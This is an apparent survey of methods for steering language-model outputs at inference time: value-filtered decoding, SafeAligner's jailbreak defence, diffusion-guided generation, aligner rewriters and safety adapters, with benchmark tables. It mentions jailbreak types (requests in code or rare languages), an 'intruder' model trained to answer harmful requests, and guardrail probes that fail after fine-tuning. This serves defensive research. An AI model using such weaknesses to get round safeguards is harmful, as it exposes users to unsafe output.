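The 100% figure for the earlier methods is less bad than it sounds, because a changed reply may be just as good. A method that picks among many candidates will also usually produce different wording, even if it barely steers the model. The results on HH-RLHF are better evidence of damage. There, the earlier methods made safe replies less helpful, while the filter did not make them significantly less so.

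The table also shows that the filter measurably improves safety only when it is allowed to change many safe replies. The safety figures have a standard error of about two percentage points, so at α = 5% there is no measurable gain on either dataset. At that setting the filter changed about 17% of replies on HH-RLHF. Safe replies can make up at most about 4 percentage points of that, so the probe must have caught roughly three quarters of the unsafe replies, which the filter then changed without making them safe. This is probably because a low threshold still admits tokens that are likely to lead to a harmful ending. On BeaverTails, safety clearly improves only at α = 45% or more, which allows the filter to change nearly half of all safe replies.

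In one direct comparison on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, the filter's replies were safe 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5% of the time. Controlled decoding, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), scored 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. But for this test Einbinder and colleagues set λ to 0.2, the weakest of the five settings they tried elsewhere, because in theory it best matched their own threshold. In their wider comparison, the filter's replies stayed closest to the core model's on all three datasets, but on PKU-SafeRLHF the filter balanced safety and helpfulness no better than the other methods.

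All the safety figures depend on the judgement of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which also labelled the replies that trained the probe. If Llama consistently misjudges some kinds of reply, the probe may have learned the same errors, and the test would not reveal them. The researchers agreed with Llama's judgement on 91% of 280 sampled replies.

Filtering can also make individual replies worse. When a user asked how to make a crack pipe, the unchanged model gave a reply that the judge rated safe. The filtered reply started with a similar warning but then described how to build one.

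### A pair of models against jailbreaks

*SafeAligner* applies the idea behind DExperts to defending against jailbreaks. It uses 628 harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one, to fine-tune a "sentinel" model on the safe replies and an "intruder" model on the harmful ones. At each token, the method subtracts the intruder's probabilities from the sentinel's, multiplies the difference by a weight that sets the guidance strength, and adds the result to the core model's probabilities.

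They tested it against five kinds of jailbreak, including requests in code or in less common languages. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe), and the table gives the averages.

| Core model | No defence | SafeAligner | Best of the other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.37 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.83 | 4.24 | 3.21 |
| Phi-3-small | 3.15 | 4.82 | 4.32 |

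SafeAligner helped most where alignment training had left the core model weak. On Llama-3, a simple safety reminder in the prompt did slightly better than SafeAligner. On Qwen1.5, SafeAligner scored 4.92 against three of the attacks but only 2.96 against requests written in code. This lowest score matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the attack that works.

This kind of controller carries its own risk because the intruder is a model trained to answer harmful requests. Whoever runs the controller has to keep the intruder from being stolen or misused.

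### What the controller needs from the core model

GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts need only the core model's next-token probabilities while they run, and may not need all of them. Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

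Value-filtered decoding changes only the choice of token, but its probe reads the model's activations. An outside company therefore could not add it to a model whose interface does not expose activations. Einbinder and colleagues suggest that the companies that develop models could release value classifiers for them.

The controller must also share the core model's vocabulary if the software combines their token probabilities entry by entry, as GeDi and DExperts do. If entry 500 is "river" in one model and "ing" in the other, the combined probability is meaningless. FUDGE's classifier needs the same vocabulary because it takes the core model's tokens as input. Liu and colleagues could guide GPT-3 with controllers built from GPT-2 because the two models share a vocabulary. A classifier that reads candidates as plain text doesn't need a shared vocabulary, but it has to run separately on each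 candidate.

Even within one method, a controller may work only with the model it was made for. SafeDecoding, an earlier defence, steers the first few tokens of a reply using a safety expert fine-tuned from the core model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compares several methods on recent models but leaves out SafeDecoding for three generations of Qwen and two Gemma models, because no official expert exists for them.

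## Diffusion Guided Language Modeling: control planned before the text is written

A controller that reweights tokens steers a text one word at a time, and the core model cannot revise words it has already written. Diffusion Guided Language Modeling (DGLM), published in August 2024 by Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell University, applies control before the model writes. A separate network first drafts the gist of the continuation as a list of numbers, a classifier steers this draft, and then the language model writes the text.

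### The complaint about word-by-word control

Lovelace and colleagues argue that changing token probabilities causes errors that cascade. Suppose a controller for positive sentiment is steering a complaint about a late train, and it raises the probability of "delightful" so far that the text becomes "The train was two hours delightful". The core model would almost never have written this, so its training has prepared it badly to continue from those words, as it now must. The controller's next adjustment also starts from a text that is already strange. Huang and Tang (2025), in *CtrlDiff*, describe the same weakness in left-to-right writing with or without a controller.

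The argument is plausible, but the Cornell paper does not measure cascading, which would require checking whether the text gets worse the further it runs from the first intervention. The paper reports only average perplexity over whole texts, which gives the argument mixed support. DExperts raised perplexity from 53.6 to 160.8 when it steered towards positive sentiment, as the argument predicts, but only from 34.4 to 36.0 when it steered away from toxicity.

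### Turning noise into a plan

Diffusion models first became known for generating images. To train one, a developer takes a real example x, stored as a list of numbers, and mixes it with random noise ε:

z = k·x + √(1 − k²)·ε

z is nearly the original example when k is close to 1, and pure noise when k is 0. A network learns to estimate x from z and the noise level.

To generate a new z, the software starts from pure noise. It runs the network to get an estimate, moves z a little towards that estimate, and repeats this at a slightly lower noise level. DGLM takes 50 such steps. The first estimates are vague because pure noise is compatible with every training example, but they sharpen as the noise falls. No number in z is final until the last step, so later steps can correct a bad push from the controller. Lovelace and colleagues see this as the main advantage over changing token probabilities.

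DGLM applies diffusion to sentence embeddings because diffusion makes small changes to numbers, and words can't be changed that way. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, 768 in this case, that an encoder network computes from a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if their wording differs. DGLM uses an existing encoder, Sentence-T5, and keeps it frozen.

One of the paper's examples starts with the opening "Cycle, published by the CTC, is running". The method continues it like this:

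1. Sentence-T5 converts the opening into an embedding.
2. The diffusion network starts from noise and produces the embedding of a possible continuation, using the opening's embedding as context.
3. During these steps, a logistic regression pushes the new embedding towards the attribute.
4. A small network, the prompt generator, converts the result into eight soft tokens. These are lists of numbers that go into the language model's input like tokens but don't correspond to real words.
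5. The language model takes the opening and the soft tokens, and writes the continuation one token at a time.

Positive steering produced a continuation in which the magazine was "getting better every time", while negative steering produced a complaint about a news section "with no substance at all".

The language model follows the plan only loosely. Lovelace and colleagues compared embeddings of the finished texts with the plans, on a scale where two random texts score about 0 and identical texts score 100. The average similarity was 58.5, compared with 36.7 when the soft tokens carried only noise. Some looseness is deliberate, because it lets the language model smooth over small errors in the plan. But no later component checks whether the finished text has the attribute.

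### How hard the classifier pushes

At each step, the diffusion network supplies the gradient of log p(z), the direction in which the noisy embedding becomes more plausible. (The technical name for this gradient is the score.) Bayes' rule adds a correction for the attribute a:

∇ log p(z|a) = ∇ log p(z) + s · ∇ log p(a|z)

The second term comes from the classifier, and s is the guidance strength.

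The classifier learned from clean embeddings, while z is noisy. The software therefore applies it to the diffusion network's current estimate of the clean embedding, x̂. Early estimates are unreliable, so it also tries 32 random points around x̂ and combines the results. This costs very little, because logistic regression only multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

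σ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x̂ + b))

The derivative of log σ with respect to the total is 1 − σ, and the gradient of the total is w, the list of weights. The push is therefore

∇ log σ = (1 − σ) w

If the classifier gives the plan a 0.2 probability of having the attribute, the push is 0.8w. At 0.9 it is only 0.1w. The push fades as the plan improves, whereas PPLM's sentiment controller takes steps of the same length however high its score already is. (Strictly, the software traces this gradient back through the diffusion network to z, which changes its size and direction.)

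Bayes' rule corresponds to s = 1, but Lovelace and colleagues used values from 5 to 500. With s = 1, a plan that the classifier rates at 0.9 is favoured by a factor of 1.8 over an equally plausible plan rated at 0.5. With s = 20, the factor is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. At that strength, the method favours plans that the classifier is almost certain about, so the classifier's mistakes matter more.

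### Results on toxicity and sentiment

To test toxicity control, Lovelace and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 5,000 neutral openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They trained their classifier on labelled online comments and scored the continuations with Perspective API. Because Perspective API changes over time, they also used its current version to rescore texts that earlier researchers had released. Under the current version, unsteered GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 25.4% of openings, compared with 52.0% in the DExperts paper. Much of that drop probably comes from changes to Perspective API, so toxicity figures from different years are hard to compare.

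| Method | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25.4% | 34.4 |
| GPT-2 after further training on non-toxic text | 9.1% | 24.9 |
| PPLM | 24.0% | 40.8 |
| GeDi | 5.1% | 170.5 |
| DExperts | 2.2% | 36.0 |
| DGLM, no guidance | 21.8% | 28.8 |
| DGLM, s = 5 | 2.5% | 30.7 |
| DGLM, s = 10 | 1.3% | 33.5 |
| DGLM, s = 20 | 0.5% | 38.2 |

At s = 10, DGLM beat DExperts on both measures, but part of its lead in fluency existed before any steering. Guidance at that strength raised DGLM's perplexity by 16%, while DExperts raised GPT-2's by 5%. The further-trained GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity, although "Diffusion Guided Language Modeling" claims that DGLM's was lower than every baseline's.

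The sentiment tests used 5,000 neutral openings from web text. The classifier was trained on product and film reviews, and a separate, much larger classifier was used to evaluate the results.

| Method | Positive texts, steering towards positive | Perplexity | Positive texts, steering towards negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 62.1% | 53.6 | 62.1% | 53.6 |
| PPLM | 64.9% | 137.1 | 54.0% | 199.1 |
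| GeDi | 94.4% | 140.4 | 9.7% | 170.7 |
| DExperts | 96.9% | 160.8 | 8.2% | 61.7 |
| DGLM, s = 20 | 96.5% | 29.1 | 11.2% | 33.3 |
| DGLM, s = 100 | 98.0% | 24.3 | 4.8% | 32.8 |

DGLM controlled sentiment about as well as DExperts, with far lower perplexity. Oddly, its perplexity fell as the guidance got stronger, from 35.6 without guidance to 24.3 at s = 100 for positive text. Phrasing also varied less across continuations. Strong guidance may simply have made the model use more stock phrases of praise, which have low perplexity. Human raters could have settled this, but the paper reports only automatic scores.

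### Paying for the plan once

GeDi and DExperts run extra models at every token, while DGLM computes its plan only once, however long the text is. The table shows running times relative to plain GPT-2. The figures for the older methods come from the DExperts paper.

| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.0 |
| GeDi | 2.9 |
| DExperts | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 270.1 |
| DGLM, 32 tokens | 7.4 |
| DGLM, 64 tokens | 4.4 |
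| DGLM, 128 tokens | 2.6 |
| DGLM, 256 tokens | 1.7 |

By these figures, making the plan takes about as long as writing 200 tokens. DGLM is faster than DExperts for texts longer than about 80 tokens, and faster than GeDi for texts longer than about 110.

But a single plan may not control a long text. The language model learned to follow plans on sequences of at most 96 tokens, and the paper doesn't test whether the attribute lasts for 256 tokens. If a developer had to make a new plan every 64 tokens, the running time would stay near 4.4 however long the text was.

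### How separate the controller really is

Lovelace and colleagues claim to have decoupled training from attribute control. This is accurate for each new attribute, because a developer only has to train a logistic regression with 768 weights and a constant.

Before any attribute control was possible, though, Lovelace and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself, together with the prompt generator, so that it would respond to the soft tokens. They then trained the diffusion network separately. They used 10 million web texts and trained each part for 250,000 steps, all on a single graphics card. Training a small research model this way takes little compute, but a company with a large chat model would face a much bigger job and would have to check that the fine-tuning had not weakened the model's alignment training. An outside company with only black-box access could not do the fine-tuning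 at all.

Unlike value functions, the diffusion network and the attribute classifiers are not tied to a particular language model, because they work only with Sentence-T5 embeddings. A developer who replaced the language model could in principle keep both and repeat only the fine-tuning that teaches the new model to follow plans, though the paper does not test this.

The same group's next system, *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026), is less separable because it trains the language model and the diffusion planner together, as one network with 956 million weights, on about 16 billion tokens. Each attribute still needs only a small classifier, and the system reduced toxicity and positive sentiment with less loss of fluency than DExperts. But the joint training changed the language model. GPT-2 Large, the starting model, averaged 43.6 on eight multiple-choice tests.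 The new system averaged 47.6 with the planner and 41.5 when its language model scored the answers alone. The new training data may explain some of the difference.

There is little evidence on combining attributes. For two attributes, DGLM adds the classifiers' losses, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities and treats the attributes as independent. The paper shows a handful of texts steered by both topic and sentiment, and leaves measurement to future work. In one, the method had to continue "Therefore, we will not" with something negative about technology. The output was a refusal to review some software, which is negative mainly because of how the opening is phrased. Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, have since worked out rules for guiding towards two attributes at once, towards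 either of two, or away from one, and tried them on synthetic data, images of handwritten digits, text and antibody sequences.

Lovelace and colleagues also doubt that linear classifiers can "robustly capture complex attributes". Given one toxic and one harmless comment, theirs ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time, compared with 95.7% for positive and negative reviews. A linear classifier can also push in only one direction, w, whatever the text is about. The embedding itself could be a problem for dangerous content. It records the gist of a passage, so a warning about a poison and instructions for making it might have similar embeddings.

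### Guided diffusion since 2024

In DGLM, an ordinary language model still writes the words, but other researchers have built diffusion models that write the text themselves. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these, LLaDA-8B, performs about as well as the similarly sized LLaMA3-8B. Most of these models start from a row of blanks instead of numerical noise and fill in a few at a time, usually where they are most confident.

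In the common version of this procedure, a word stays fixed once the model has filled it in. The model can fill in words in any order but can't change them later, so it loses much of the error correction that made diffusion attractive for control.

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) derives the same guidance rule from Bayes' rule, using a classifier that scores partly blank text. It also describes classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the attribute as an input. This method needs no separate classifier, but the model has to learn the attribute during training, so the control is no longer external.

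Huang and Tang applied classifier guidance to a model that writes in blocks, using diffusion within each block. Human judges found the intended sentiment in 84.9% of its texts, compared with 72.8% for PPLM and 87.1% for CTRL, which was trained with control codes. The test used only 15 openings. Huang and Tang also varied the guidance strength, with a classifier judging sentiment and people rating fluency from 1 to 5:

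| Guidance strength | Intended sentiment | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 30.6 | 4.51 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 35.2 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 88.6% | 43.9 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 90.5% | 56.7 | 3.89 |

Most of the benefit came by guidance strength 1, and raising the strength further caused most of the damage. Steering one attribute can also introduce another. In one sample, the model was asked to continue "Once upon a time" with negative sentiment and wrote about mercenaries who torture schoolgirls and kill millions of people, which would count as a success under a sentiment classifier.

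Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) guided two larger models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*. Their controller is a reward model, a language model fine-tuned to score the general quality of a reply. To get a gradient, they feed the reward model a mix of two inputs at each position, a blend of all the candidate words, as PPLM does with its classifier, and one sampled word. The mix leans towards the blend where the diffusion model is confident and towards the sampled word where it is not. Used alone, a blend of many words would resemble nothing in the reward model's training data. If only the sampled word were used, its gradient would still be applied to the blend, which is inaccurate when the two are far apart.

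Tejaswi and colleagues compared guidance with drawing four unguided drafts and keeping the best. With Dream-7B and fairly random sampling, guidance raised the best reward on three sets of prompts from 2.99, 1.65 and 5.11 to 3.91, 2.44 and 5.70. But they used the same reward model to steer and to score the drafts. An independent judge model's ratings rose much less, from 4.15, 3.91 and 4.02 to 4.25, 3.98 and 4.04, and the last gain is within the margin of error. Guidance helped more when sampling was less random and the unguided drafts were nearly alike. When they took more than four gradient steps per round of filling in, the judge's ratings collapsed, although on one set of prompts the reward was still rising at five steps.

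Guidance also undermines the main advantage of these models, which is speed. They are fast because they fill in several blanks at once, but words chosen at the same time may not fit together. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, found that reward guidance makes such clashes more common, raising the share of prompts with at least one clashing pair from 58% to 90%. Filling in one word at a time avoids the clashes, but then each word requires a run of the diffusion model and a forward and backward pass through the reward model. FastGuide computes the guidance once for a group of words, then fills them in one by one, updating the diffusion model's own predictions after each. This made guided writing up to 4.4 times faster than the fully sequential version, with similar reward scores.

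Tejaswi and colleagues also used their controller to produce training data. Fine-tuning the diffusion model on replies generated under guidance raised its reward by up to 70% more than a standard reinforcement learning method did after the same number of training steps. The fine-tuned model can write without the controller, but its developer can no longer remove the controller's influence by detaching it.

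## Aligner models and safety adapters: alignment as a separate module

DGLM steers a text before the language model writes it. An aligner is a second language model that takes a user's question and the core model's finished answer, and writes a corrected answer. Two groups developed the idea at about the same time. Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Aligners*, wanted to avoid repeating alignment training for every new model and every criterion. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, wanted a correction module that developers could attach to any model, including one whose weights they cannot see.

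Apple researchers later tried to get the same independence by attaching small networks that read a frozen model's internal activations (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*).

### Training a rewriter on synthetic corrections

To train a rewriter, a developer needs many bad answers paired with good ones. Ngweta and colleagues had a larger language model, Falcon-40B, write nearly all of them:

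1. The researchers wrote 20 examples, each with a type of question, a topic and a question. One asks what to do if an interview panel discriminates against a disabled candidate.
2. Falcon-40B used these as models for new topics and then new questions.
3. The researchers wrote a prompt with a few principles (care, politeness and fairness for the "ethical" rewriter) and worked examples of a bad answer, a critique and a correction. In one, someone asks for the fastest route from Boston to New York and gets abuse, and the correction politely suggests a navigation app. Another example leaves a good answer alone.
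4. With this prompt in front of each question, Falcon-40B wrote a bad answer and a corrected one.

The training data contained a little over 100,000 entries for each of three criteria: ethical, factual and helpful. Each entry had a question, a bad answer and a correction. The researchers fine-tuned small models to predict the correction from the question and the bad answer. To add another criterion, a developer mainly has to write new principles and examples.

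Those examples define the criterion in practice. The "helpful" prompt includes an example question about whether all Christians are hypocrites. The example marks a refusal as a fault and replaces it with the answer that some are, "because they rarely practice what they preach". The "ethical" prompt calls for fair treatment of groups, so the two rewriters could easily change the same answer in opposite ways.

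Ngweta and colleagues explain with a simple model why a small rewriter might be enough. They represent the core model's answer to a question x as

φ(x) = f(x) + θ₁T₁(x) + θ₂T₂(x) + …

Here f(x) is the content, which requires a large model to produce. Each T is a style, such as politeness, and each θ is the strength of that style. A rewriter receives φ(x) and only has to add one T.

The model suits politeness better than truth, since correcting a false answer means changing its content. In line with this, GPT-4 preferred the smallest ethical rewriter's answers to the originals 61% to 65% of the time. For the smallest factual rewriter, the figure was 39% to 45%, so by this measure it made answers worse more often than better. For the best factual rewriter, built on Microsoft's Phi-2, it was 50% to 57%.

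### Deciding when to rewrite

Each of these rewriters comes with an inspector, a classifier fine-tuned from BERT, which is an older and much smaller language model. The inspector gives the question and answer a score between 0 and 1, and the software calls the rewriter if the score is below 0.5.

When there are several criteria, the software starts with the one that has the lowest average score across a batch of answers. It rescores each answer after every rewrite. Suppose an answer scores 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.4 for ethics and 0.8 for factuality, and the helpful rewriter runs first. If the rewritten answer scores 0.6 for ethics, the ethical rewriter doesn't run.

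This can fail when criteria conflict. In a simulation with two opposing styles, alternating between the two rewriters did not raise both scores above the required level within five rounds. The real criteria conflicted less. When Phi-2 rewriters corrected answers from Llama-2-70B, most of the improvement in all three scores came from the first rewrite. But the inspectors were trained on the same Falcon-40B text as the rewriters, so they may partly give higher scores to answers that sound like Falcon's corrections.

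Ji and colleagues send every answer to their rewriter without using an inspector, so the rewriter has to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. They first train it to copy answers, then to correct them, using 50,000 examples. Human annotators wrote about 27% of the corrections, GPT-4 about 43% and Llama2-70B-Chat about 7%. The researchers kept original answers that already met their principles.

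A rewriter that copies a good answer still has to generate all of it again. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026), the rewriter avoids most of that work by returning an empty string when it finds no harm. The rewriter in *Stream Aligner* (2025) copies or corrects each sentence in turn instead of waiting for the whole answer.

### Results across core models

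Ngweta and colleagues corrected answers from Falcon-40B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, three models with no alignment training. They compared the corrected answers with the originals, with answers from each model's aligned chat version, and with corrections of the same originals by the other group's rewriter. The questions came from four categories of BeaverTails. The table shows how often two automatic judges ranked the Phi-2 rewriters' version higher, with GPT-4's figure first and that of PairRM, a small open model, second.

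| Compared with | Falcon-40B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 79.9% / 77.0% | 81.1% / 75.5% | 79.7% / 78.0% |
| Answer from the chat version | 68.7% / 67.0% | 66.3% / 66.0% | 71.5% / 50.5% |
| Rewriter by Ji and colleagues | 38.5% / 42.7% | 35.4% / 36.8% | 39.1% / 44.2% |

The rewriters clearly improve on unaligned models. Both judges also preferred them to the chat versions, although PairRM's 50.5% against the 70B chat model is close to a tie.

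In the last row, the Phi-2 rewriters lose to the other group's rewriter, but they beat it about 60% to 65% of the time on the synthetic test questions. Each group won on the data most closely tied to its own work. Falcon-40B generated the synthetic questions, and Ji is also the first author of BeaverTails. The other group's rewriter is also larger, with seven billion weights.

BeaverTails has ten more categories of harm, which the three criteria were not designed to cover. The Phi-2 rewriters still improved on unaligned Llama-2-13B there, but were less effective. Ngweta and colleagues propose training more rewriters for the gaps, so a developer has to know in advance which harms to cover.

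Ji and colleagues tested one rewriter on eleven core models. Their score is the percentage of comparisons the corrected answer wins minus the percentage it loses. A score of 20% could mean 50% wins, 30% losses and 20% ties, so it does not mean that harmful answers fell by 20%. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter rewriter on two sets of mostly harmful questions.

| Core model | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA |
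|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +25.8% | +28.0% | +18.6% | +16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | +9.3% | +7.0% | +9.3% | +8.4% |
| Claude 2 | +30.3% | +42.1% | +58.4% | +69.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | +47.0% | +70.7% | +34.9% | +38.2% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +2.4% | +4.1% | +5.2% | −6.6% |
| Average of all eleven | +21.2% | +26.4% | +27.6% | +16.1% |

The average helpfulness gain of 68.9% claimed in the paper's abstract comes from separate tests of empathy and dialogue summaries. On the safety questions in the table, the average gain is 21.9%.

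The evidence for portability is good but narrower than a test on eleven models suggests, because six of those models had written original answers for the rewriter's training set. Averaged over both harmlessness tests, the gain was about 30% for those six and 17% for the other five. Some of the difference is probably because the other five were better aligned to begin with, which left less to correct.

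The judges may also have favoured longer answers. When a user asked for brothels in Tokyo, GPT-4 replied in one sentence that it couldn't help, and the rewriter expanded this into a paragraph about consent, illegality and meeting people at local events. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length on average, and they had the largest gains in helpfulness in the table. However, answers from the Llama2 chat models got shorter, and human raters who evaluated a smaller version of the rewriter gave results close to GPT-4's.

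Ji and colleagues also compared rewriting Alpaca-7B's answers with fine-tuning Alpaca-7B on the same corrections. The rewritten answers were about as harmless as those from supervised fine-tuning (+0.4%) or direct preference optimisation (+0.1%), a common alignment method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They were much more helpful, by 23.1% and 49.1% respectively. But rewriting requires a second model to generate a second answer, which fine-tuning avoids.

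A rewriter is easy to replace when a better one appears. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) tested three released rewriters on answers from unaligned models, and granite-aligner beat the other two on nearly every benchmark except HarmfulQA.

### An adapter that reads without writing

A rewriter has to judge from the text alone whether an answer is dangerous or false. The core model has already computed much of the information needed for that judgement, and Apple's adapters reuse it. They read the core model's activations without changing them, so its calculations stay the same. By contrast, developers add steering vectors to the activations to alter the output.

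Krishna and colleagues tried three designs for classifying text. The simplest is a linear probe on one layer, a type of controller that Anthropic has also used in production. The second is a stack of small layers that reads every layer of the core model. The third, which usually works best, is a miniature copy of the core model, with layers one-sixteenth as wide, that runs alongside it. Each layer of the copy receives the activations of the matching layer in the core model. The researchers first trained the copy to imitate the core model's predictions, then to recognise unsafe text.

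The tests of these designs used four core models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The comparison below includes standalone classifiers of about the adapter's size (25 to 51 million weights) and of the core model's size. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe text above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the four core models.

| Task | Small standalone | Linear probe | Best adapter design | Full-size standalone |
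|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (ToxiGen) | 0.92 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Unsafe user inputs (AEGIS2.0) | 0.89–0.90 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Unsafe responses (BeaverTails) | 0.89–0.90 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Hallucination (Summedits) | 0.59–0.62 | 0.62–0.83 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.88–0.93 |

The paper's claimed improvement of "up to 53%" is for hallucination detection, where the small standalone classifier did little better than guessing. The task is to spot a summary that contradicts its source document, which requires comprehension that the adapter can get from the core model. The gain was only 0.03 to 0.04 for detecting unsafe inputs and responses.

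The adapter performed nearly as well as the full-size classifiers and sometimes better. It added less than 1% to the core model's computation, compared with 100% for a full-size classifier. It also added about 5% to the running time in code not optimised for speed.

### Setting the strength at run time

An adapter can also shift the output towards safety. It produces its own logits, and the software mixes them with the core model's:

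output = softmax[ λ · z_core + (1 − λ) · z_adapter ]

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The predictions come from the core model alone at λ = 1 and from the adapter alone at λ = 0. Guidance strength is therefore 1 − λ, and a developer can change it for each request without retraining.

Mixing logits this way raises the core model's and the adapter's probabilities to powers and multiplies them, as PPLM's fusion step does. As an invented example, suppose the core model gives "Sure" 80% and "Sorry" 20%, while the adapter gives them 10% and 90%. At λ = 0.5, the mixed probabilities are proportional to √(0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28 for "Sure" and √(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.42 for "Sorry", which normalise to 40% and 60%.

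Writing good text is harder for a small network than classifying it, and the miniature copy wrote poorly by itself. This improved its safety score, because the StrongREJECT test measures how useful a reply is to someone with a harmful request, and incoherent text is not useful. Krishna and colleagues then built two replacements. One is an improved miniature that learns a correction to the core model's logits. The other duplicates the core model's last two layers and fine-tunes only the duplicates, which adds about 6% to the computation.

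The best results came from combining two adapters. A classifier first judges the user's request. If the request looks safe, λ is 1 and the core model answers alone. Otherwise, the steering adapter takes over.

### Safety and task performance

The core model in this test was Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. The ordinary alignment training used the same preference data as the adapters and was done with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that learns a small update to the weights. MT-Bench rates conversation quality out of 10.

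| System | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | Safe replies, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B unchanged | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15% |
| Ordinary alignment training | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66% |
| Classifier and duplicated layers | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55% |
| Classifier and improved miniature | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74% |

Alignment training lowered Zephyr's scores on both general tests by about 10%. The improved miniature lowered them by about 3% and 5%, with equal or better safety. Duplicating layers left the first score unchanged and lowered the second by 2%, but fewer replies were safe.

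Much of the advantage seems to come from the classifier, not from keeping the steering separate. When the duplicated layers handled every request, they lowered the StrongREJECT score by 86% and kept 92% of the MT-Bench score. Alignment training made a similar trade-off, lowering the StrongREJECT score by 93% and keeping 90% of the MT-Bench score. The improved miniature did worse than both, lowering the StrongREJECT score by 45% at its best setting. A developer could use the same classifier to switch on the LoRA update only for requests that look unsafe, which would probably recover much of the lost performance too. The core model would then have to process those requests again.

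The classifier's mistakes reduce both usefulness and safety. When it judges a request safe, the user gets exactly the answer Zephyr would have given, so the improved miniature's loss of 2.5 points on MMLU must come from exam questions that the classifier flagged as unsafe. It must therefore have flagged at least 2.5% of the questions. When the classifier judges a harmful request safe, Zephyr answers it without any protection. The test used only plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, so the 74% doesn't measure how well the system resists jailbreaks.

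### Portability against access to internals

A rewriter needs only black-box access to the core model, so Ji and colleagues could correct GPT-4 and Claude 2. It also does not have to share the core model's vocabulary. Both properties make it more portable than any controller that acts during generation. However, a small rewriter may not be capable enough to correct the text it is given, as the weak factual rewriters show.

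An adapter relies on one particular network to interpret text. *Heirloom* (2026), which deals with adapters that personalise a phone's language model, describes an upgrade that leaves the old adapter unable to attach to the new model. The new model has fewer layers, most of its layers use a different kind of attention, and its vocabulary has different token numbers.

Further safety training of a core model can make its safety probe unreliable, even if the model's architecture stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) fine-tuned core models while leaving their safety probes unchanged. After fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the probes' error was 5.5 to 5.8 times as large as after the same amount of fine-tuning on general instructions. These estimates are rough, with intervals from about 2 to 10. The effect was already present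 after 25 training steps.

Safety training does not always have to be repeated in full for each new model. *SafeGene* (2026) packages it as a removable update to the weights. To move the update to another model, the method uses a few safety examples to relearn only one number per layer, which sets the update's strength in that layer. But the update has to fit the new model's weights, so the method is more helpful for moving between variants of one model than for switching to a different model family.

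### Cost for three criteria and four core models

Suppose a company has four core models with seven billion weights each and wants to control three safety criteria. Krishna and colleagues report that, on a machine with eight graphics cards, preparing a miniature copy took 1.5 to 2 days, training a classifier took 2 to 3 hours, and alignment training took 15 to 25 hours, whether for an adapter or for the core model. The estimates below use the midpoints of these ranges, which are 42, 2.5 and 20 hours.

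The remaining inputs are assumptions. A rewriter takes 20 hours to train and its inspector takes 2.5. For each core model, all three classifiers start from the same miniature copy. Ordinary alignment training covers all three criteria in one run. The totals exclude data collection and testing, so they understate what every method requires.

| Method | Train everything | Revise one criterion | Add a fifth core model |
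|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewriters with inspectors (assumed times) | 68 hours | 23 hours | 0 hours |
| Adapters that classify | 198 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| Adapters that steer (duplicated layers) | 240 hours | 80 hours | 60 hours |
| Ordinary alignment training | 80 hours | 80 hours | 20 hours |

The rewriters need three training runs regardless of the number of core models, while the adapters need twelve, one for each pair of criterion and core model. For classifying adapters, most of the 198 hours goes into the four miniature copies. After that, revising a criterion takes only 10 hours, less than for any other method. But if the company replaces all four core models, it must repeat the full 198 hours. Adapters that steer save no training time compared with ordinary alignment training, and Krishna and colleagues did not test several of these adapters together.

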